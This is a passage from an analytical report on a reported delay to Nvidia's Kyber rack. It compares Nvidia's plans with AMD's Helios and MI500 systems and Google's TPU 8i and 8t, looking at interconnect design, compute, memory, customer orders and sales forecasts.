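In March, Nvidia planned to join eight Kyber racks to make Feynman's largest system. If Nvidia keeps to that plan, it needs Kyber by the time that system ships, so it has a strong reason to keep working on the rack. But if Kyber arrives only in late 2028, the Rubin Ultra version could appear at about the same time as its successor, Feynman. Customers might then skip the Rubin Ultra version.

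The summary also lists co-packaged optics as having entered mass production, which weakens SemiAnalysis's June warning about optics unless the firm meant much larger volumes than Nvidia is now making. But the item appears under Nvidia's networking business, so it probably refers to switches for the slower network between racks, not the optical NVLink switches that NVL576 would need.

### Why Kyber Galaxy is a different product

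On 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a system designed with SpaceX for data centres in orbit. Nvidia describes it as Vera Rubin NVL72 computing in a dense form that can survive in space, so it has half as many GPUs as Kyber NVL144 and uses the chip that is already shipping. The announcement therefore does not show that the Kyber rack is on schedule, despite the shared name.

杨 (2026) reports in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* that Kyber Galaxy has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, tolerates radiation and uses no internal cables. Nvidia says it takes up about a third of the space of the equivalent system on Earth. Liquid would carry the heat to radiators that unfold from the satellite. For now, Kyber Galaxy is a reference architecture, a design that other companies can build from. 杨 notes that large data centres in space still depend on launch costs and reliable hardware.

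One of the two chassis in a Kyber rack would have the same number of processors as Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia may therefore have based Kyber Galaxy on a single Kyber chassis, and its lack of cables would fit a midplane design. This is a guess, since an ordinary Vera Rubin NVL72 also has that many processors.

Even if the guess is right, a few working boards for satellites would be weak evidence about Kyber. Nvidia could make 100 boards and send the best five into orbit, but to sell Kyber racks in 2027 it needs thousands of good midplanes at an acceptable cost. The announcement suggests that Nvidia has not given up on the Kyber name, so cancellation, the worst case in the Jefferies note, looks a little less likely.

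### How earlier disputes turned out

Nvidia has faced several reports of delays since 2024. Its more specific denials have held up better than its vague ones.

| Dispute | What the report claimed | Nvidia's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chip, August 2024 | A design flaw would delay it by three months or more | Production was on track to increase in the second half | Nvidia fixed a flaw, and large-scale production started about one quarter late |
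| Blackwell racks, November 2024 | Racks with 72 GPUs were overheating | Engineering changes were "normal and expected" | Large deliveries came in spring 2025 |
| Rubin, August 2025 | A redesign would leave few chips to sell in 2026 | The report was incorrect and Rubin was on track | Shipments began in August 2026, within the promised half-year |
| Vera Rubin, July 2026 | It could be slightly late | The reports were "not true" | Shipments began the next month |
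| Kyber, July 2026 | It would come in 2028 | "Our roadmap is intact" | Not yet known |

The first Blackwell dispute is the closest match, because SemiAnalysis was involved and Nvidia gave a vague answer. In May 2024, Huang told investors that Blackwell shipments would begin in Nvidia's second financial quarter and increase in the third, and that customers would have data centres running in the fourth. In early August, the technology news site The Information reported the design flaw. Within days, SemiAnalysis published its own account, which blamed the packaging that joins Blackwell's two dies and expected the disruption to last into the first half of 2025.

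Nvidia declined to discuss rumours, but on 28 August it told investors that it had changed the chip's mask so that more of the chips would work. It moved the increase in production to its fourth fiscal quarter, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In October, Huang acknowledged a design flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault.

Nvidia's statement that production was on track for the second half turned out to be true, because the fourth quarter is in the second half of its financial year. It was also compatible with a delay of about three months from the plan Huang gave in May. Kress's "on track" in November 2026 is compatible with even more outcomes, because she gave neither a product nor a date.

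The Blackwell delay did little financial damage. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with the "several billion" Nvidia had forecast in August. SemiAnalysis was right about the defect but less accurate about Nvidia's workaround. It expected a simpler chip, the B200A, to fill part of the gap, but Nvidia never brought a product of that name to market. Its forecast that Oberon will replace Kyber is safer because Nvidia already makes Oberon.

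Blackwell's rack proved harder to produce than its chip. Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of Blackwell GPUs by January 2025, while its suppliers were still dealing with overheating, leaks and faulty connections in the 72-GPU racks. By May, Nvidia said the largest cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 of those racks a week. Kyber is also a new rack design, so Blackwell is a better precedent for it than Vera Rubin, which reused the Oberon rack.

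Nvidia has also gone back to older hardware to keep a chip on schedule. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had postponed a new circuit-board design, Cordelia, and put Blackwell Ultra on the previous board to ship it sooner. Blackwell Ultra arrived in 2025 as planned. Putting Rubin Ultra in Oberon would be the same kind of choice on a larger scale, and Nvidia could again say that the chip was on time.

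The 2025 dispute over Rubin favours Nvidia. The Taiwanese brokerage Fubon, not SemiAnalysis, reported that Nvidia was redesigning the chip to compete better with AMD. Nvidia named the product and rejected the report outright, and a first quarter with $20 billion of sales is hard to reconcile with Fubon's forecast of limited volumes. Fubon may still have been partly right about the design, because Nvidia later raised the memory bandwidth for each GPU from the 13 terabytes per second it announced in March 2025 to 22.

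The product shipped when Nvidia had said it would in both cases where the company contradicted a report directly, but the reported problem was real in the two cases where it answered in general terms. "Our roadmap is intact" looks more like the general answers. However, four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and two of them involve the same generation of hardware.

SemiAnalysis's record on Nvidia delays rests mainly on Blackwell, where others reported the problem first. Its revenue forecast is a different kind of test. On 30 June it predicted that Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue would beat Wall Street's expectations by about 20% in the half-year to January 2027. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the first of the two quarters was $107.6 billion, 5.6% above the $101.87 billion analysts expected just before the results. Analysts had probably raised their estimates after Nvidia's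 own forecast in August; if so, revenue beat their June estimates by more than 5.6%. The $107.6 billion also includes networking, while the forecast covered only computing. SemiAnalysis was right to expect more than Wall Street did, but the 20% figure can't be checked until Nvidia reports its fourth quarter.

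## Does a Kyber delay help AMD and Google?

A Kyber delay probably helps AMD and Google only a little in 2027. Google had announced domains much larger than Kyber's before anyone reported a delay, and AMD was reportedly planning one. The AMD racks that large customers began installing in 2026 have 72 GPUs, the same as Nvidia's current rack, so customers can't have bought them to get a larger domain. A delay could matter more for 2028, because it would give customers a reason to doubt Nvidia's roadmap and a stronger negotiating position.

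### SemiAnalysis's argument

SemiAnalysis wrote in its July thread that AMD's MI500X or Google's TPU 8i could overtake Rubin Ultra in scale-up capability, according to 龙. That is a claim about hardware, not sales. For the delay to win AMD or Google customers, three things have to be true:

- Nvidia sells no Rubin Ultra domain larger than 72 packages until 2028.
- AMD or Google ships a larger domain before then.
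- Customers want the larger domain enough to move orders away from Nvidia.

If SemiAnalysis is right about Kyber, Nvidia's scale-up systems are limited to 72 packages, apart from a few possible NVL576 systems. Tom's Hardware accepted this limit and concluded that AMD and Google might have more competitive scale-up systems in 2027 and 2028. It compared Nvidia's 72 GPUs with up to 256 accelerators (AI chips of any kind) for AMD, roughly 1,024 to 1,152 for Google's TPU 8i, and 9,600 for Google's training chip, TPU 8t.

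But all of these domains would also be larger than Kyber's. AMD's system would have 1.8 times as many accelerators as a Kyber rack and 3.6 times as many as an Oberon rack. TPU 8i's domain would have about 7 times as many as Kyber and 14 times as many as Oberon. By this measure, Nvidia would be behind even if Kyber arrived on time, and the delay widens the gap.

### AMD's Helios and MI500

AMD launched Helios, its first rack-scale AI system, on 23 July 2026. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes a rack with 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 CPUs. Each GPU has three links to each of 12 switch chips, so data between any two GPUs passes through only one switch, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. Each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, counting both directions, the same as Rubin. AMD runs UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, over Ethernet hardware. Tom's Hardware considered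 the design as good as Nvidia's rack on paper but warned that Ethernet could limit its actual performance.

AMD (2026) advertises 15% more FP4 computing power, 50% more memory and up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the Vera Rubin NVL72. The tokens-per-dollar figure is AMD's own estimate for a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. It relies on projected rental prices, and a 23% cut in Nvidia's price would cancel the advantage.

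Accounts of Helios's schedule conflict. The Next Web wrote that AMD would ship only engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and start mass production in the second quarter of 2027, but AMD later described faster progress. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that chief executive Lisa Su told analysts in November that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online. Those racks may not all be serving customers, since Reuters described Meta as still testing early systems.

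Helios has the same domain size as Oberon, so AMD needs Helios's successor, Helios 500, to overtake Nvidia. AMD promises the MI500 GPUs for 2027, and ServeTheHome expects the rack late that year. AMD has not announced how many GPUs will share a domain. The figure of 256 comes from an earlier SemiAnalysis report. Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 AI GPUs, Verano CPUs* relayed it with a warning that the plans were early and could change. SemiAnalysis is therefore the source for both Nvidia's reported delay and the size of the AMD system that might benefit from it.

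The report describes AMD's system as 256 GPUs and 64 CPUs spread over three linked racks. Cloud companies reportedly rejected Nvidia's two-rack NVL72x2, and they might also object to AMD's three racks, although AMD could arrange them differently.

Building the switches looks feasible. Each Helios switch chip already serves 216 links, three for each of its 72 GPUs. A chip with 256 ports of the same speed could connect to every GPU in the larger system, so any two GPUs would still be one switch apart. AMD would need 36 of these chips, up from 12 in Helios, to give each GPU the same number of links.

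Distance is the harder problem, because copper reaches only a metre or two at these speeds. AMD said at the Hot Chips conference in August that its next generation would start moving to optical links, according to ServeTheHome (2026). If AMD needs co-packaged optics, it could face the same shortage that SemiAnalysis expects to hold back NVL576, unless it accepts the cost of plug-in converters.

Even if AMD meets its schedule, its lead may be short. ServeTheHome reports that AMD will still be increasing production of the first Helios through the second half of 2027. If Helios 500 arrives late that year, most customers would probably receive it in 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects Kyber.

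### Google's TPU 8i and TPU 8t

Google has designed its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for more than a decade. On 22 April 2026, it announced TPU 8t, mainly for training models, and TPU 8i, mainly for running them. Vahdat promised in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both would be generally available "later this year", but NAND Research lists late 2027 for both. If NAND Research is right, TPU 8i would reach outside customers at about the same time as Helios 500. Google's statement is better evidence of its plans, but it doesn't guarantee that the chips will arrive on time.

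Google's large domains do not depend on a new rack like Kyber or on a future generation of optics. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes TPU 8t's network as an established design that Google has extended to 9,600 chips. TPU 8i uses a new layout that joins up to 1,152 chips, but only 1,024 are active at once, which explains the range Tom's Hardware gave. The other 128 are presumably spares.

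### Switches, torus and Boardfly

In Oberon, Kyber and Helios, every GPU can reach every other through one switch. TPUs pass data from chip to chip, so a message may cross many chips. TPU 8t uses a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each chip links to six neighbours and the two ends of every row join to form a ring. The farthest chip is halfway around each ring. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that a message in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips needs up to 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8). A grid of 20 × 20 × 24, one possible arrangement of 9,600 chips, would need up to 32.

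Each hop takes time and uses bandwidth that other messages could have used. Both new TPUs have 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) per second of link bandwidth per chip, according to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8*. If that counts both directions, as Nvidia's 3.6 terabytes per second does, each of the six links carries 200 gigabytes per second each way.

If every chip in the 20 × 20 × 24 grid sent data evenly to all the others, half of each chip's data would have to cross to the other half of the grid. Only 800 links run between the halves in each direction, and together they carry 160 terabytes per second. Because only half of each chip's data crosses, each of the 4,800 chips on one side could send about 67 gigabytes per second (160 terabytes ÷ 2,400). A Rubin GPU can send 1,800 gigabytes per second inside its rack and 200 between racks, so for this kind of traffic a TPU 8t would have less bandwidth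 within its grid than a Rubin GPU has between racks. This would hold even if Google's figure counted only one direction, which would double the TPU's limit to 133 gigabytes per second.

Real training jobs rarely send data this way. Gupta and Mugazambi write that a torus is very efficient for training dense models, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Engineers can also keep mixture-of-experts traffic within a small part of the torus. A 9,600-chip torus is therefore very useful for large training runs, but it can't do everything a 9,600-GPU NVLink domain could.

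For TPU 8i, Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly, because models with many experts often need to send data between any two chips. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and 36 groups form a pod. Copper cables connect the boards within a group, while fibre and optical circuit switches connect the groups. These switches set up light paths between fixed points instead of directing each message separately. The longest route between two chips takes seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of the same size.

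Boardfly still has much less bandwidth between groups than a switched rack has between GPUs. Each board has 16 outside links, 11 to other boards in its group and five to other groups. A group of eight boards therefore has 40 links to share among 35 other groups. At 200 gigabytes per second per link, its 32 chips can each send about 250 gigabytes per second to the rest of the pod, only slightly more than a Rubin GPU can send between racks. Each chip can send about 550 gigabytes per second to other boards in its group. By bandwidth alone, a 32-chip group is a closer match for an Oberon rack than the whole pod is.

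Seven hops over dedicated links could still take less time than a trip through a general-purpose network. Google reports that Boardfly cuts latency by up to 50% in communication-heavy work, and that a special circuit speeds up the on-chip part of combining results by up to five times. Both figures are relative to Google's earlier designs, so they do not show whether TPU 8i responds faster than Nvidia's racks.

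### Computing power and memory

Google's TPU 8i is also slower than Nvidia's Rubin. It reaches 10.1 petaflops in FP4, about a fifth of Nvidia's figure for Rubin. Both chips have 288 gigabytes of fast memory, but Rubin can read it at 22 terabytes per second and the TPU 8i at 8.6. Tom's Hardware judged that the new TPUs still trail Nvidia's and AMD's chips in raw specifications.

The table assumes that Rubin Ultra has two dies and half the computing power Nvidia announced for the four-die version. The link speeds count both directions, on the assumption that Google's figure does too.

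| System | Chips per domain | Links and speed per chip | FP4 per chip | Memory per chip | FP4 per domain | Memory per domain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon | 72 | Switched, 3.6 TB/s expected | 50 petaflops | 0.38–0.5 TB | 3.6 exaflops | 28–36 TB | Planned for 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber NVL144 | 144 | Switched, 3.6 TB/s expected | 50 petaflops | 0.38–0.5 TB | 7.2 exaflops | 55–72 TB | Planned for 2027; delay to 2028 reported |
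| AMD Helios (MI455X) | 72 | Switched, 3.6 TB/s | 40 petaflops | 0.43 TB | 2.9 exaflops | 31 TB | Shipping since the third quarter of 2026 |
| AMD MI500 system | Up to 256 (reported) | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Planned for 2027 |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,024 active | Boardfly, 2.4 TB/s | 10.1 petaflops | 0.29 TB | 10.3 exaflops | 295 TB | General availability planned for 2026 |
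| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 3D torus, 2.4 TB/s | 12.6 petaflops | 0.22 TB | 121 exaflops | 2,070 TB | General availability planned for 2026 |

The figure for Rubin Ultra's memory is a range because of another rumour. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*, relays a claim that Nvidia will use memory stacks with 12 layers instead of 16 because suppliers had trouble making the taller ones. Eight of the shorter stacks would hold 384 gigabytes instead of about 512.

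The FP4 figures are not strictly comparable either. AMD's claim of a 15% lead implies about 35 petaflops for each Rubin GPU, not 50. AMD used Nvidia's figure for "dense" calculations, in which the chip does all the arithmetic, so the 50-petaflop figure probably depends on skipping some of it. If the same ratio applies to Rubin Ultra, an Oberon rack would have about 2.5 exaflops and a Kyber rack about 5.

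Even so, the gap in computing power is much smaller than the gap in chip counts. A TPU 8i pod has 14 times as many active chips as an Oberon rack with Rubin Ultra, but only about three times the computing power by Nvidia's figures, or four times by the dense figures. If MI500 GPUs were no better than today's MI455X, 256 of them would have 10.3 exaflops and 110 terabytes of memory. The MI500s should be faster, but nobody outside AMD can say by how much.

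Nvidia first planned Kyber to have 14.4 exaflops, which would have been more than a TPU 8i pod. The reported changes to the chip and the rack each halve that figure, so AMD and Google gain as much from the smaller chip as from the delay to the rack.

### What large customers have ordered

OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, with the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026. In February 2026, more than four months before SemiAnalysis's thread, AMD and Meta announced an agreement to install up to six gigawatts of AMD GPUs. Anthropic agreed on 22 July to install up to two gigawatts of MI455X GPUs in Helios racks. That was 17 days after the thread, but Anthropic and AMD had probably been negotiating for much longer. AMD also lists Microsoft and Oracle among Helios's customers.

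Helios doesn't give these customers a larger domain than Nvidia does. Morgan (2026), in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*, offers a simpler explanation for their interest. The largest cloud companies want an alternative to Nvidia to keep pressure on its prices and reduce the risk of depending on one supplier. Both reasons would apply even if Kyber were on time. Some capacity in the Meta and OpenAI agreements could still go to MI500 systems, and a larger domain might influence how the two companies divide later orders.

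Google has been attracting outside customers for its TPUs too. In a review of the previous TPU generation, SemiAnalysis listed Anthropic as the first, followed by Meta, SSI (Safe Superintelligence) and xAI. XPU.pub also names Anthropic and Meta as customers whose needs influence Google's chip plans. Since both companies are also installing AMD racks, they appear to be adding suppliers rather than replacing them. Google Cloud also offers Nvidia's Vera Rubin alongside the new TPUs because "one size doesn't fit all".

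AMD's orders are still small next to Nvidia's sales. On AMD's November earnings call, an analyst put the company's planned deployments for all of 2027 at roughly three gigawatts. By a rough conversion, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its October quarter alone corresponds to about four gigawatts, using the revenue-per-gigawatt rates it gave investors in August for Vera Rubin and Blackwell.

### What makes switching hard

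Software has long been Nvidia's main protection against competitors, because engineers have spent years tuning AI programs for its GPUs. Tests of Nvidia's own racks have shown that better software can raise output several times over on the same hardware. A customer that moves to a larger domain with poorly tuned software could easily get less output.

AMD is trying to close the gap with help from its customers. Anthropic and AMD plan to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and optimise software for AMD's GPUs, while OpenAI is adapting its Triton programming tools. AMD has also made its software easier for coding agents to work with. If AI agents can do most of the tuning, it will become cheaper to switch away from either AMD or Nvidia.

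SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Google's software than AMD's. It wrote that AMD was "still learning" to put testing first, while Google had decades of software engineering experience. It expected Google's TPU software for outside users to mature quickly. TPUs can already run programs written in JAX, Google's own framework, but support for PyTorch, which many AI developers use, was still in preview in April.

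AMD and Google also buy from many of the same suppliers as Nvidia. TSMC makes the new TPUs with a version of its 3-nanometre process, which was limiting the supply of AI chips in March. Su told analysts that AMD was working with its suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory. Each MI455X needs 50% more memory than a Rubin GPU, so a memory shortage could limit AMD's output more than Nvidia's. TPUs use an older type of memory, HBM3E, but the same few companies make it.

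A Kyber delay does little to ease these shortages, because Nvidia would put the same dies and memory into Oberon racks. It might free some capacity at factories that make high-end circuit boards and 800-volt equipment, but AMD and Google would need more chips and memory to increase their sales much.

Customers also commit far in advance. Kovar reports that AMD has been planning its 2027 deployments with customers, down to which data centre will receive which GPUs. Nvidia's buyers plan about as far ahead. A company that read SemiAnalysis's thread in July 2026 could probably change little of what it would install in early 2027, though its orders for 2028 were easier to change.

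Google's chips are also limited by how customers get them. In Vahdat's announcement, customers use the new TPUs through AI Hypercomputer, Google Cloud's combined system of chips, networks and software. That suits AI developers that rent their computers much better than cloud companies such as Microsoft or Amazon, which compete with Google and want chips for their own data centres. Google may be moving beyond rental, since SemiAnalysis called it a challenger in "merchant silicon", meaning chips that a company sells to others. If Google sells complete TPU systems widely, customers will have to install its optical switches and learn to run a network quite unlike Nvidia's.

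### Nvidia's sales outlook

In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the 2028 financial year from 70% to about 75%. That year runs roughly from February 2027 to January 2028 and includes the six months in which Kyber was due. If Nvidia's managers expected a late rack to drive away many customers by the end of that year, they would have had little reason to raise the forecast. Nvidia can sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks, and it expects supply to limit its sales throughout the period.

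AMD expects to grow at a similar rate from a much smaller base. Su forecast that total revenue would rise by more than 80% in 2027 and that data centres would provide about 80% of that total (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*). Data centres provided 64% of AMD's revenue in the third quarter. If that share is typical of 2026, AMD's data-centre revenue would grow by about 125% (1.8 × 80 ÷ 64 = 2.25). AMD's data-centre revenue was about 8% of Nvidia's in the latest quarter and would rise to about 10% if Nvidia's data-centre business grew by 75%. Nvidia would still add far more revenue than AMD.

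Nvidia's sales can rise quickly while its market share falls. As a hypothetical example, suppose it has $80 billion of a $100 billion market. If its sales grow by 75% while the market doubles, it will have $140 billion of a $200 billion market, and its share will have fallen from 80% to 70%. SemiAnalysis seems to have expected something like this. On 30 June, it forecast that Nvidia's revenue would beat expectations, and a headline from the same day, in 龙's list of related articles, quotes it as saying that Nvidia was losing market share.

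A shortage also hides what customers would prefer. When every supplier sells all it can make, a company that wants a 256-GPU domain may buy an Oberon rack because it can get one. Nvidia could lose the customers with the most demanding models and still report the same total revenue by selling those racks to someone else.

Competition can also lower Nvidia's prices without reducing the number of chips it sells. SemiAnalysis estimated that competitive pressure had saved OpenAI about 30% on its computing fleet before OpenAI had installed any TPUs. If customers believe AMD and Google will have larger domains while Kyber is late, they can ask Nvidia for better terms on Oberon racks. Nvidia has little reason to agree while supply is short, but that would change if supply caught up with demand before Kyber arrived.

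The delay could also damage Nvidia's reputation for keeping to its plans. Morgan quotes an old data-centre saying that "Customers don't buy products, they buy roadmaps." AMD once lost much of its credibility by withdrawing from the server market, and Morgan estimates that it took a decade to regain it. One late rack is a much smaller failure, especially if the chip arrives on time. But a customer deciding in 2027 what to install in 2028 has to choose between a Kyber rack that may already have been delayed once and an AMD system whose size AMD has not announced. Nvidia's current forecast ends in January 2028, so it would not include most of the sales that depend on that choice.
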